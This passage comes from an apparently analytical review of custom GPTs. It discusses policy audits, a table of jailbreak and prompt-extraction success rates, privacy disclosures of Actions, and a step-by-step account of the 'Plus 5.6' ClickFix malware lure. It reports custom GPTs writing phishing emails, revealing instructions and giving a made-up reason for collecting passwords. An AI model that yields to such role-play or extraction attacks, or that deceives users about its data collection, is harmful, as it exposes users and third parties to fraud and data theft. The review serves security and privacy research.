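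The paper does not split the comparison by area, so the pooled difference of 2.9 points could also hide a much larger one in a single area. If each area supplied about a third of the 688 sets and all 34 custom-only failures were romantic, customisation would account for up to 15 points there and nothing in the other two. The difference could instead lie mainly in the other two areas, because the romantic assistants failed so often that plain ChatGPT almost certainly failed most of their questions too.

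### A rule that plain ChatGPT cannot break

The test judged single answers, so plain ChatGPT could fail the romance questions by playing along with one request for affection. But OpenAI's rule covered only GPTs "dedicated" to romantic companionship, and plain ChatGPT isn't dedicated to that, even if it sometimes gives an affectionate answer.

Under this rule, the builder is responsible even if the base model gives a matching answer. The builder broke the rule by choosing the purpose, naming the assistant "girlfriend" and publishing it. The affectionate words came from the base model, but it only made the purpose easy to achieve, so calling the violation inherited would be misleading.

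The academic rule, "Don't misuse the platform to engage in academic dishonesty", was addressed to people rather than models. A student who hands in a generated essay as their own work is the one being dishonest. The builder may not know about it, and the conversation with ChatGPT may not reveal it. The comparison does show that the base model will write such essays, but it is less clear whether OpenAI regards this as a fault in the model.

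The privacy rule suits the comparison better because instructions for secretly monitoring someone are harmful whether they come from a custom GPT or plain ChatGPT, and the listing's stated purpose changes little. But privacy had the fewest failures, so it contributes little to the overall result.

### What only the custom GPTs did

Rodriguez and colleagues report that several romantic assistants kept up a highly emotional tone, took on an explicit romantic persona, and inserted links to outside services that advertised similar chatbots. Plain ChatGPT did none of these things when asked comparable questions.

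The researchers attribute the links to deliberate steering by the builders. They could not read the builders' instructions, but it is hard to see how else the links would have got there. A base model might produce a web address on request, but it would be unlikely to end a declaration of love with an advertisement unless instructed to. The paper does not report how many assistants did this.

The links probably matter more than the extra 2.9 points, because a user who follows one leaves ChatGPT for a service whose safeguards and data practices OpenAI does not control. Yet under a binary verdict on romance, an assistant with such links fails just as a plain model that wrote one affectionate sentence does. An auditor who wants to know what builders add should record links and personas separately.

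### Builder or platform

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that builders struggle to comply with OpenAI's policies when the base model does not, and that OpenAI should make its models comply before offering them for customisation. OpenAI can do more than anyone else about behaviour that custom GPTs share with the base model, because a change to that model reaches every assistant at once. Removing one custom GPT still leaves the user with plain ChatGPT, which gives much the same answer.

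However, *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, a 2025 test of whether models follow an organisation's own rules, offers some evidence that builders can reduce violations. It first put prohibited requests to several models with only their built-in training to guide them, then repeated the requests with the organisation's rules in the instructions. Violations fell for every model. These requests were single questions, and the study treats long conversations as a harder case. Still, the builder of a homework helper could probably reduce the number of finished essays it produces by adding a few sentences to its instructions.

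It seems reasonable to divide responsibility by what each party controls. A builder who advertises undetectable essays is responsible for promoting that use, even if plain ChatGPT would write them too. The builder of a document-search tool that also happens to write essays has done much less wrong, and OpenAI is better able to fix the problem. The builder is responsible for adding personas and outside links, and OpenAI is responsible for continuing to distribute the assistant.

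Rodriguez and colleagues also claim that most customisations are "superficial", which goes further than their data because their questions tested only three rules. An assistant could match GPT-4's results on all three and still differ from it in other ways, including where it sends the user's data.

### Tricking an assistant

Ogundoyin and colleagues also compared custom GPTs with base models, but used manipulation instead of plain requests. They drew a random 5% sample from an existing collection of 349,000 custom GPTs and found 14,904 of the sampled GPTs still available. They then tried seven attacks, scoring each as a success or a failure, and sent the same prompts to eight OpenAI models without customisation.

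The paper presents its results as covering all 14,904 assistants, but the headline percentages match a smaller group of 4,648. That group consists of every sampled assistant in seven store categories, plus 200 from "Other" and 200 uncategorised ones. "Other" and uncategorised assistants made up about two thirds of the full sample, so the percentages describe the seven categories much better than the store as a whole.

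| Attack | Custom GPTs that gave in | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Other six models that gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play to obtain dangerous instructions | 96.5% | Gave in | Gave in | 2 |
| Getting the assistant to reveal its instructions | 92.9% | Resisted | Resisted | 0 |
| Request for a phishing email | 91.2% | Resisted | Resisted | 0 |
| Request for a manipulative message to steal a login | 80.1% | Resisted | Resisted | 0 |
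| Role-play to obtain malicious code | 69.5% | Gave in | Resisted | 1 |
| Reverse psychology | 51.4% | Resisted | Resisted | 4 |
| Order to adopt an identity without rules | 6.0% | Gave in | Resisted | 0 |

Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that custom GPTs are more vulnerable than base models, and that customisation can pass on or worsen existing weaknesses. In the most striking result, all eight base models refused to help with phishing, while about nine in ten custom GPTs complied, including many in categories unrelated to email, such as Lifestyle. This gap is far bigger than the one Rodriguez and colleagues found.

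However, the paper gives only a single yes or no for each base model and attack, which is too little to estimate how often the model would comply. In the last row of the table, GPT-4 complied with the order to drop its rules, but only 6% of the custom GPTs did. This gap more likely means that one result for GPT-4 is a poor guide to its usual behaviour, or that many of the assistants were running on another model, than that customisation protected nearly all of them.

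Ogundoyin and colleagues asked the 21 assistants that had resisted every attack and the 114 that had resisted none which model they ran on. Those that answered all named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, a faster variant. The researchers infer that the base model does not determine an assistant's resilience and that builders of the resistant ones had added protection. However, models are unreliable at identifying themselves. The 21 had also refused to reveal their instructions, so nobody could check what their builders had written.

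The test of hidden instructions is also uneven because plain ChatGPT has no builder's instructions to reveal. A leak from a custom GPT therefore can't show that customization made the base model worse at keeping such instructions secret.

### Open to attack is not the same as harmful to users

In these attacks, the user is the attacker. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), the preprint version of the study, explicitly assumes that users are "curious and untrustworthy", while builders may be honest or malicious.

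An honest user may never encounter any of these weaknesses. If somebody can talk a recipe assistant into writing a phishing email, the person who receives the email is at risk, but other users can still get recipes. If the assistant reveals its instructions, the builder may lose an idea to a competitor. Conversely, an assistant could resist all seven attacks and still insert a malicious link into an innocent conversation, which the prompts would not detect.

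Ogundoyin and colleagues define exploitable and malicious assistants separately, then use the two terms interchangeably because both kinds can serve unethical purposes. This blurs the distinction that matters most to someone choosing an assistant. Their finding that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection supports the case for stronger safeguards against manipulation, but it does not show that those GPTs mistreat their users or that their builders broke a rule.

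### The models have changed since the tests

Both audits describe models that ChatGPT no longer uses. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it, according to Techzine, a technology news site. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it in their custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's retirement notice. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from both ordinary chats and custom GPTs on 11 March.

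If most of the violations came from the base model, a change of model could alter the behaviour of thousands of assistants without any edits by their builders. The personas and links should last longer, because the instructions behind them stay in place. The overall failure rate could rise or fall. Techzine reports that OpenAI wanted its newer models to make fewer unnecessary refusals and let users adjust their warmth. Those changes could make plain ChatGPT more willing to answer some of the audit's questions, particularly the romantic ones.

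No one appears to have published a repeat of the paired comparison on later models. The nearest evidence comes from *BMMS* (2026), which tested whether models under pressure would follow written rules for their behaviour. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec, and GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%. This suggests that custom GPTs now start from a somewhat more compliant model, but *BMMS* tested neither custom GPTs nor the store's rules, so its figures cannot be used to update the 55.5% or the 52.6%.

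Researchers can still put the old questions to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but they can no longer test the old custom GPTs on that model. A new comparison would have to use the same current model for both the custom GPTs and the baseline, and record which model it was. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that workspaces now use GPT-5.5 by default but can temporarily switch on some older models, so even two colleagues' tests of the same assistant may not be comparable. The comparison may become easier for plugins because they work inside ordinary ChatGPT. An auditor could ask the same question with a plugin switched on and then off, and repeat the test often enough to separate the plugin's effect from chance.

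## What assistants' connections to outside services collect, and what privacy policies disclose

A custom GPT can answer exactly as plain ChatGPT would and still send the user's words to another company through an Action, which connects it to an outside service. Actions are easier to study than other parts of a custom GPT because builders must specify what data each one accepts. Two teams compared these specifications with privacy policies. One reported that 5.8% of Actions disclosed what they collected, and the other reported that 15% of GPTs did. The percentages measure different things, and neither team could tell how much data left ChatGPT.

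### From the specification to the request

A builder who adds an Action supplies a specification, a file in a standard format called OpenAPI. It lists the outside service's address, the operations the service offers and the fields, or parameters, that each operation accepts. Each field has a name and usually a short plain-language description, such as "city to search for".

When somebody uses the assistant, ChatGPT loads the specification into the model's prompt, alongside the builder's instructions. If the service seems likely to help with the user's request, the model picks an operation and fills in its fields with whatever in the conversation seems to fit their descriptions. ChatGPT sends the completed request to the service, and the model uses the reply in its answer.

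The user may first see a request for permission. In mid-2024, users could allow the request once, always allow it or decline it, according to *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators* (Ma, Maidhof and colleagues, 2025).

The model has to read what a field is for before it can fill it in, so specifications describe their fields in terms that auditors can read too. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, sent each GPT's identifier to the OpenAI server that supplies the GPT's public details and received the complete specification of every Action. Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, found specifications in the traffic between their own browser and ChatGPT. An auditor can therefore examine thousands of Actions without running any of them.

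### One Action worked through

Campus Companion, the invented study assistant, sends drafts to a grammar service. Suppose its specification has four fields, and the service's whole privacy policy is "We process the text you submit in order to correct it."

The auditor first gives each field a data type from a fixed list, or taxonomy. Builders describe the same type of data in many ways, so the auditor has to classify "mail", "student's e-mail" and "where to send the report" as email addresses. The auditor then looks for a sentence in the policy that covers each type.

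| Field | Builder's description | Data type | Covered by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| draft | Full text to check | Text the user submits | Yes |
| student | Name to print on the report | Name | No |
| mail | Where to send the report | Email address | No |
| lang | Language of the draft | Language | No |

The policy covers one of the four fields. How serious the gap is depends on the auditor's rules. An auditor interested only in personal data might ignore the language field. If the service added "We may also collect personal information" to its policy, one auditor might accept that as a vague disclosure of the name and email address, while another might require the policy to list both.

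If a student writes "I'm Ana, please check this" and pastes in an essay, the model would probably fill in the draft, name and language fields and leave the email field empty. The Action would then not receive Ana's email address, even though it can collect email addresses.

### What 4,592 Actions asked for

Wu and colleagues collected 119,274 GPTs in May 2024, almost all of them through independent directories (their table of sources gives 119,543 without duplicates). Only 4.6% of the GPTs had an Action. These had 4,592 Actions in total, with 40,261 field descriptions.

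To build a taxonomy, the researchers started from the data types that Google uses for Android apps and adapted them by reading 1,000 field descriptions. They then had GPT-4o classify the rest, giving it the five most similar hand-labelled descriptions each time. It put 35% of them under "other", so the team added new types, after which 8% remained unclassified. The final taxonomy has 145 data types in 24 categories.

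Three people checked the classifier on 2,013 randomly chosen descriptions. It assigned the right category to 92.8% and the right data type to 91.5%. Many of its mistakes involved fields with an empty description or fields that could hold several kinds of data, such as one for the user's name or, if that was unavailable, the GPT's name.

Nearly half of the Actions (49.84%) collected five or more data items, and about a fifth collected ten or more. Those counts include many harmless items, such as time periods and settings. The table lists some of the data types and the share of GPTs with an Action that collected each one.

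| Data type | Share of GPTs with an Action |
|---|---|
| Search query | 46.5% |
| Web address | 25.6% |
| Email address | 6.5% |
| API key | 6.1% |
| User identifier | 4.6% |
| Name | 3.8% |
| GPS coordinates | 2.3% |
| Access token | 2.2% |
| Password | 0.7% |
| Medical record | 0.1% |

Most of this data is expected, since a search service needs a query and a map service needs a place. Collecting credentials is harder to justify. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI forbids Actions to collect API keys and passwords, yet 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions (about 500) had one that requested some kind of security credential. Fewer than 40 of these GPTs asked for passwords, and most of the others asked for API keys, which give a program access to a service. A stolen API key can be costly, but for most users it is less dangerous than a stolen email password.

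Cax TaskPal, a task manager, was one of the assistants that did ask for passwords. Its Action collected the user's name and password in plain text. The assistant told the researchers that it needed them for OAuth, a standard way of logging in. OAuth exists largely so that people don't have to give their password to another company, so the explanation made no sense, and the model may have made it up.

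Another assistant, built to check chest X-rays for pneumonia, sent the user's X-ray to its builder's server. The researchers could not open the privacy policy for that Action.

Wu and colleagues also compared first-party Actions, which the GPT's own builder runs, with third-party Actions, which other developers run. Third-party Actions collected only 6.03% more data items on average. The researchers classed an Action as third-party when its web domain differed from the GPT's. This rule could misclassify Actions that builders run on rented cloud space, so the reported 82.9% share of third-party Actions may be too high.

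The breakdown by data type also suggests the opposite, since search queries, web addresses and API keys are all more common among first-party Actions. The first-party and third-party columns may have been swapped. "Integrated applications" appear in 8.1% of first-party Actions and 0.1% of third-party ones, yet Zapier, one of the most widely used third-party Actions, collects exactly this data. The 6.03% figure is therefore weak evidence that outside developers collect more data than builders do.

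### One service in many assistants

Builders can use ready-made Actions from several companies instead of writing their own, and a few of these appear in hundreds of GPTs. WebPilot, which fetches web pages, was in 6.06% of the GPTs with Actions. AdIntelli, an advertising service, was in 3.50%, or roughly 190 GPTs. AdIntelli received the name and description of each GPT it was embedded in and keywords from the conversation.

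If a user asks one assistant for diabetic recipes, a second for cheap flights and a third for advice on a divorce, and all three contain the same advertising Action, one company's server receives all three requests, each labelled with the assistant it came from. Each assistant's builder can see at most part of this data, and the user may not know that the company exists.

To connect the requests, the company still needs something that shows they came from the same person, such as an email address, a login or a fixed user identifier. Wu and colleagues list three data types for AdIntelli, none of which identifies a user, so they describe its "potential" to track people and do not claim to have observed it doing so. Gapier, a bundle of tools found in 1.60% of the GPTs with Actions, could track people more easily because it can collect email and IP addresses.

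A company can also learn more than it should from a single assistant. About one in eleven GPTs with Actions had more than one, and all the Actions in a GPT share the same conversation. Healthy Chef, a recipe assistant, had one Action for recipes and another for advertising. The recipe service received the ingredients and dietary preferences, while the advertising service received the user's whole question, including the health details.

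Users are unlikely to be able to work out what data a GPT's connections collect. OpenAI requires a privacy policy for each Action but none for the GPT as a whole, and Wu and colleagues note that the chat page did not list the Actions. Zapier could also connect to thousands of other services, which no single policy could describe.

### Checking policies one data item at a time

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the policies matched the specifications. They could download a policy for 93.96% of the Actions. A language model picked out the sentences about data collection, compared each data item with those sentences, and gave it one of five labels. A disclosure was "clear" if a sentence named the data, "vague" if it covered the data in broader terms, "omitted" if no sentence covered it, "ambiguous" if sentences contradicted each other, and "incorrect" if the policy stated that the data was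 not collected. If several labels applied, they used the best one.

For most data types, privacy policies usually omitted any mention of collection. They disclosed the collection of email addresses, names and street addresses most often, and none disclosed the collection of health data. Still, the policies for almost half of the Actions disclosed, at least vaguely, more than half of what those Actions collected.

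Many privacy policies had little to do with the Action they were linked to. More than a third (38.56%) served several Actions. Among policies that appeared at least four times, a third belonged to some other company, such as Google or GitHub, 27.0% were empty and 5.3% were OpenAI's own. Another 17.8% contained only code that builds the page when opened in a browser. A person following the link might have seen a proper policy that the researchers' program missed, so some disclosures counted as missing may exist.

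In their abstract, Wu and colleagues describe 5.8% of Actions as "clearly disclosing" their data collection. In the results, however, that figure appears to cover all Actions whose disclosures were either clear or vague. One example had 20 disclosures, all vague, so the share of Actions with only clear disclosures must be lower.

The other correction is for the model's mistakes. Two people checked its labels for 625 data items from 113 Actions. Counting undisclosed items as positives, accuracy was 87.44%, precision 86.57% and recall 98.77%. The model found nearly all the undisclosed items, but about one in seven of the items it flagged had been disclosed.

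Together, these three figures imply that the model missed nearly half of all genuine disclosures. They are consistent with a sample of about 474 undisclosed and 151 disclosed items, in which the model wrongly flagged about 73 of the disclosed items as undisclosed. A third of its errors came from broad statements such as "we collect all user input", which it did not connect with the user's queries. Others came from synonyms, such as "sex" for "gender".

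An Action passes only if every item passes, so these errors make a wrong failure more likely as the number of items grows. If the model recognised each genuine disclosure 52% of the time, independently, an Action that properly disclosed five items would pass about 4% of the time. The errors were probably not independent, since so many involved queries, and the calculation relies on averages from a small sample. Still, well over 5.8% of Actions probably had policies that covered their data at least vaguely.

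### Fields that can carry personal data

Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues had a narrower focus in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, looking only for personal data, such as names, locations and medical histories.

The study combined GPTs collected in April 2024 with an existing dataset, for a total of 343,122 GPTs. Of these, 8,192 had an Action. About a third of those had specifications too irregular to process, which left 5,286 GPTs with 44,102 parameters in total. The excluded GPTs may well have been made by more careless builders.

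The researchers drew up 83 categories of personal data and labelled 775 parameters by hand. They used these labels to train a small language model, RoBERTa, which then classified the whole collection. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.87 across the categories, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o.

The model assigned 15,392 parameters, or 35%, to a category of "sensitive or identifying" data. Three categories account for about two thirds of them.

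| Category | Parameters | Share of all 44,102 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | 5,083 | 11.5% |
| Web address | 2,568 | 5.8% |
| Language | 2,493 | 5.7% |
| Password | 779 | 1.8% |
| Email address | 654 | 1.5% |
| All other personal data | 3,815 | 8.7% |
| No personal data | 28,710 | 65.1% |

A field for the language of a translation reveals very little about anyone, and a web address may point to a public news story. But conversation text can include anything the user types, from a dinner plan to a diagnosis. Excluding web addresses and languages lowers the share to about 23%, and excluding conversation text as well lowers it to 12%.

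The password category probably also includes API keys and access tokens. It appears in about 9% of the GPTs, which is close to the 9.1% Wu and colleagues reported for all security credentials and far above the 0.7% they reported for passwords.

Carrillo and colleagues then compared the personal data each GPT could send with what its privacy policies disclosed. They classed 792 GPTs (15%) as "complete" because their policies named every type of personal data they could send. They classed 2,258 (42.7%) as "partial" because the policies named only some types, used general terms or belonged to a parent company. Another 2,004 (37.9%) were "broken", with no working policy or one that mentioned none of the relevant data. The remaining 232 had policies in languages that the analysis tool could not process.

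Policy text was available for only 3,400 of the 5,286 GPTs, so most of the broken cases were probably missing or unreadable policies. Some links led to unrelated pages, including 142 to the Canadian government's website. Assistants that handled financial or employment data were especially likely to be among the broken cases.

Disclosure was worst for conversation text. Carrillo and colleagues count 1,831 GPTs that could send it out, and the privacy policies of about 0.5% of these fully disclosed this.

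### Why 5.8% and 15% are not rival estimates

The 5.8% and 15% figures come from counts of different things, made with different tests, so they are not two estimates of the same number.

| | Wu and colleagues | Carrillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 5.8% | 15% |
| What they counted | Actions | GPTs |
| What the policy had to cover | Every data item, personal or not | Personal data only |
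| Vague wording | Apparently enough | Partial disclosure |
| No working policy | Left out of the comparison | Broken |

The most important difference between the two studies is how they treat assistants that collect no personal data. Carrillo and colleagues could class such a GPT as complete because its policy had nothing to disclose, and 753 of their 792 complete GPTs were of this kind. For example, a GPT that sends only a football team's name to a results service could pass, whereas Wu and colleagues would have looked for a sentence about team names in its policy.

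That leaves 39 GPTs that could send personal data and disclosed all of it. Carrillo and colleagues' figures suggest that about 3,900 GPTs had at least one field for personal data, so about 1% of those disclosed everything. Most users would ask whether an assistant that takes their personal data discloses this, and 1% is a better answer to that question than 15%.

The test behind the 1% figure is strict. A policy that says "we store the messages you send us" may count as only partial, even though an attentive reader can learn a good deal from it. The language model that sorted the policies' wording into the 83 categories was right for 87.8% of a sample of 264 phrases, so some complete policies will have failed by mistake.

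The 15% is also a share of GPTs, although the abstract presents it as a share of policies. There were only 2,140 different policies, many of them shared. If a popular service rewrote its policy, dozens of GPTs could change category, but Wu and colleagues' count might change by a single Action. Hou and colleagues' earlier figure of 29.27% differs from both because it is the share of Actions with undeclared sensitive data.

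The two main studies do agree that complete disclosure was rare and partial disclosure was common. That conclusion would hold even if either study contained quite large errors.

### Data an assistant does not need

An Action can request too much data even when its privacy policy discloses everything it collects. Wei and Xue tried to measure this excess in 10,000 GPTs, which they took from a directory in June 2024 and sampled across three levels of popularity. They found that 1,568 of them, or nearly 16%, connected to outside services, several times the share in the other two collections. Popular assistants are probably more likely to have Actions, in which case users encounter them more often than a count of all GPTs would suggest.

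Wei and Xue defined two problems. Collection is "sensitive" if at least one of the data types that a GPT collects (D) is on a list of sensitive types (S):

S ∩ D ≠ ∅

The list covers personal details, financial information, health information and "conversational information", which includes any question or prompt from the user. Under this definition, a dictionary service collects sensitive data when it receives a word to look up. The breadth of the definition helps explain why 738 of the 1,568 GPTs (47%) collected conversational information.

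Collection is "unwanted" if an Action takes more than its function requires. Wei and Xue compare the data types that the function needs, here called N, with those that the Action collects, here called C. Their printed condition amounts to:

N ⊆ C

This is true whenever the Action collects everything it needs, whether or not it collects anything else. If Campus Companion's grammar service needs the draft and the language, and collects exactly those two, the condition is met and the service is wrongly counted as collecting unwanted data. The formula can also fail in the other direction. A service that collects the draft and an email address, but not the language, does not meet the condition, even though it has no need for the email address. What the definition requires is that something is in C and not in N:

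C \ N ≠ ∅

The mistake does not seem to have affected the results, because the researchers did not use the formula to calculate them. They gave a language model, Llama3-8B, each GPT's instructions and list of collected data and asked it to answer yes or no to whether each item was necessary.

The model flagged 18 of 1,293 GPTs, and Wei and Xue tested all 18 by hand. They report that four were false alarms, four had services that no longer responded, and one required users to sign up first. That leaves nine, but they list eight as confirmed.

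Six of the eight collected email addresses without needing them, often to attach to a user's feedback. More worryingly, a résumé builder asked for a "desired password" even though its server generated one itself. Users might well have typed a password they used elsewhere. Other cases are debatable, such as an assistant that wrote LinkedIn invitations and asked for the user's company, which many people would want to mention.

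Eight out of 1,293, or 0.6%, is a poor estimate of how common unnecessary collection was, because the researchers checked only the GPTs that the model had flagged, and nobody knows how many it missed. AdIntelli alone, an advertising service that no assistant needs to work, was in 3.50% of the GPTs with Actions in Wu and colleagues' collection. At that rate, it would have been in about 45 of the 1,293.

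### Requested, sent and kept

All these figures come from specifications, which show what data an Action can request but not how often users supply it, whether the model passes it on or what the service does with it. Carrillo and colleagues report that GPTs with a field for a CV had 972,649 conversations in total. Some of those users will have pasted in a CV, but others may only have asked a question about cover letters.

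An Action can also collect more sensitive data than its specification shows. A field called "query" counts as one data item, but a user may type a full medical history into it.

Carrillo and colleagues rebuilt three Actions from their dataset on their own servers to see what the GPTs actually sent. They then talked to the GPTs and printed everything the servers received.

The first Action, which looked up the weather, received the location exactly as the tester had typed it. If the tester mentioned no location, the field was empty or missing, and ChatGPT did not infer a location from the tester's internet connection.

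The second had a field for the user's original request. It received the tester's whole message, including personal information. The model had not masked names, although the field's description explicitly asked it to.

The third was a CV service with many fields, including salary, past jobs and contact details. The model tried to fill every field from the message and left blank any it found nothing for. It therefore sends more data when a service has more fields, even if the user never meant to provide that data.

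Three Actions are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, but they support using an Action's specification as a guide to what the service receives. The data the model sent depended on the specification's fields and the user's words. The researchers found no hidden identifier that would let a service recognise a returning user, but they could not rule one out for other Actions or for assistants with a login.

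Nobody outside the service can tell from the specification or from user-side tests whether the company deletes a message after a second, keeps it for years or sells it. An auditor can check whether the privacy policy contains promises about this, but not whether the company keeps them.

### Intent or misunderstanding

Undisclosed collection can be deliberate deception or an oversight, and the specifications contain some clues about which it is. The builder who asked in a field for names to be masked knew that users might send sensitive text, did not want it, and wrongly believed that ChatGPT would remove it. Someone planning to harvest names probably wouldn't have written that request.

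Other builders seem not to have known what was in their assistants. Wu and colleagues found that 1.93% of the GPTs with Actions included one called OpenAI Profile, which had been an example in OpenAI's editor and served no purpose in a finished GPT. A smaller number included Swagger Petstore, a sample that programmers use for practice. Builders who accidentally publish sample Actions are unlikely to have read their privacy policies closely.

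In June and July 2024, Ma and colleagues interviewed 23 users of custom GPTs, nine of whom had built popular ones. One builder had connected his assistants to another company's plugin to earn money from them, and copied the standard privacy policy that the company provided. Another learned only while building his GPT that he needed a policy. He searched online, found the explanations confusing and had ChatGPT write the policy.

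A policy produced in either way may not match the data collected. Ten builders, including the one with the plugin, told the researchers that they collected no personal information from users. Even if he collected none himself, the plugin, which belonged to someone else, may have done so.

Users misunderstood Actions too. One of them, who had also built two GPTs for himself, assumed that a research assistant would send out only the title and summary of an article, even if he had accidentally included his name. Carrillo and colleagues' test suggests that what an Action sends depends entirely on its fields, so one with a field for the full message would have sent his name too. Other users assumed that outside companies received everything, including their login details.

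These interviews cannot show how common innocent mistakes are. People who agree to talk to researchers about privacy for an hour are probably more conscientious than average, and a builder who was stealing data would not have volunteered. Three researchers worked on both the interviews and the study of 5,286 GPTs, so the two are not fully independent.

Some collection was plainly deliberate, since a builder would not add an advertising service to a recipe assistant by mistake. One builder whom Ma and colleagues interviewed regretted that OpenAI did not let him read users' messages, which he could have used to improve his chatbot. An Action with a field for the whole conversation would give a builder much of that access. Wanting this access is not malicious, but users ought to be told when a builder has it.

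Carelessness and misunderstanding probably explain most of the missing disclosures, given the templates, the empty pages and the links to other companies' policies. Any individual omission could still be deliberate, and a reader could not tell from the specification. In either case, the user's data leaves ChatGPT without a proper explanation.

The right remedy depends partly on whether builders are honest. Honest builders would benefit from help when they publish. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model that helps people build a GPT could also draft its privacy policy, using the specification to identify which data to include. Carrillo and colleagues would let users see and edit each request before it is sent, which would also work against dishonest builders. Ana would see her name filled in above an empty email field, and could delete her name before anything was sent.

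## Malicious links and malware behind ordinary-looking assistants

An assistant can have a harmless listing, give sensible answers and still lead its users to a website that steals their passwords. Before the GPT Store opened, *Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) described 26 ways in which malicious builders or users could exploit custom GPTs, and found 19 at least partly workable. In one example, an assistant corrects a tax form but secretly changes the user's social security number and sends the data elsewhere.

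Two later investigations found real cases. Shen and colleagues checked the websites linked from GPT Store listings in 2024. In September 2026, Huntress, a company that monitors business customers' computers for intrusions, traced malware to a custom GPT.

### Checking the websites behind the listings

Users can open the website in a builder's profile with one click from the assistant's page. A builder can phrase a description innocently, but security companies keep their own lists of dangerous websites. Shen and colleagues therefore extracted all 26,275 web domains from the listings in their store-wide crawl. Each builder can link only one domain, and the crawl included roughly 286,000 builders, so the large majority had no website to check.

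A harmless-looking address can forward visitors to a dangerous one, so the researchers had a program visit every domain, which recorded 557 redirect destinations. They checked both the domains and the destinations in VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from more than 92 security vendors. They labelled a domain malicious if at least four vendors did.

They found 50 malicious domains from 50 builders. The domains appeared on 446 assistants, about one in 1,700 of the collection. Vendors labelled 33 of the domains as phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money), 28 as malware (harmful software) and two as spam. The labels total 63 because at least 11 domains had more than one.

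Shen and colleagues also checked the addresses of outside services that assistants reach through Actions, covering all 90 from openly misused assistants and a random 500 from ordinary ones. VirusTotal flagged none. This is only mildly reassuring, because finding none in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, and a service's address reveals little about what the service sends back. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* also describes how a custom GPT could have secretly passed on conversations without an Action, through ChatGPT's code-running tool.

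### How the four-vendor rule affects errors

With more than 90 vendors, a verdict from just one of them is weak evidence. Suppose that each of 92 vendors wrongly flags one harmless domain in 1,000, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a given harmless domain is then

1 − 0.999⁹² ≈ 8.8%

Across 26,275 harmless domains, that would produce about 2,300 false alarms. The chance that four or more vendors wrongly flag a given domain is about one in 400,000, so the four-vendor rule would probably produce no false alarms.

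The choice of rule seems to matter a great deal. In Hou and colleagues' earlier check, VirusTotal marked 8.9% of the builders' domains as malicious or suspicious, while the four-vendor rule flagged 0.19% of GPTracker's. Both teams' domains came mostly or entirely from the GPT Store, so the gap probably has more to do with the rules than with the builders.

Real vendors' mistakes are not independent. Some vendors may use the same lists, so one wrong entry could produce four matching verdicts. A correct verdict about a website can also give a misleading picture of its owner, because criminals sometimes hack other people's sites to plant malware.

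A stricter rule also misses more dangerous sites. When a phishing page has been up for only a day, only one vendor may know about it, or none. Shen and colleagues took their rule from earlier studies and report no results for other thresholds, so readers cannot tell how many domains fell just short. Google Safe Browsing flagged only three domains, all among the 50, so the count depends heavily on whose records an auditor uses.

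The researchers found three builders whose websites passed VirusTotal's checks but redirected visitors to malicious sites. They may well have missed others, because the program they used follows redirects sent by a web server but does not run the scripts that many pages use to forward visitors.

### Two builders with 101 assistants

Half of the 50 builders had one assistant each, and the other half had 421 between them. Shen and colleagues describe two builders from the second group in detail.

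One of the two builders published 21 assistants for people interested in quantum computing, AI or cryptocurrencies, including some for German speakers. The descriptions promised free registration and high profits, and used upward arrows to direct readers to the link to the builder's website. VirusTotal rated that site harmless, but it redirected visitors to a phishing site. Together, the arrows and the redirect make an innocent explanation unlikely.

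A text scan could catch some of these assistants. Shen and colleagues had already counted several from the same builder among their 2,051 openly misused assistants because they promoted a trading platform. The 446 therefore overlap with the earlier count, so fewer than 446 were caught only by the domain scan.

The other builder published 80 assistants with ordinary purposes, such as writing code, designing logos and summarising AI news. Vendors had labelled the website behind the builder's name as malware. Users had 139,435 interactions with these assistants, or about 1,700 per assistant, nearly five times the average for openly misused ones.

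An interaction is a use of the assistant, not a click on the builder's website or an infection. Many users probably never looked at the builder's name, and those who clicked may not have been harmed if their browser blocked the page or they downloaded nothing. The total is also approximate, because the store displays rounded figures such as "6K+", which the researchers converted to numbers. The true total is probably somewhat higher.

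The evidence of this builder's intentions is also much weaker. Shen and colleagues argue that a domain is direct evidence of what a builder wants, since builders have to prove they own it. But they mention no arrows, redirects or promises of profit in this case, and they call the site both a "suspicious malware website" and an "identified malware website". A builder with 80 honest assistants whose website had been hacked would produce the same evidence.

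### The "Plus 5.6" campaign

In late September 2026, some people who searched Google for "chatgpt" saw, at the top of the results, an advertisement for a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6". The name resembled those of OpenAI's own models, and the address began with chatgpt.com, as TechRadar's *Hackers host fake ChatGPT model on its official website* points out. According to ETV Bharat's *Hackers Exploit ChatGPT Custom GPTs In ClickFix Malware Attacks* (2026), the attackers attributed it to a "community builder", a label that does not identify who made it.

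Plus 5.6 answered every prompt with the same message. According to SC Media's *Malicious ChatGPT Custom GPTs lead to ClickFix attack*, it told users that the main ChatGPT site was having problems and that they could continue on a backup site. The backup was a page the attackers had built with Google Sites, a tool for making websites without code. The page imitated a security check by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from automated traffic, and told visitors to copy a command and run it on their Windows computers. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix because victims carry out the attack themselves, believing it will fix a problem.

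The command installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets attackers control a computer from elsewhere. They could watch the victim's screen, switch on the camera and microphone, search files and install more malware.

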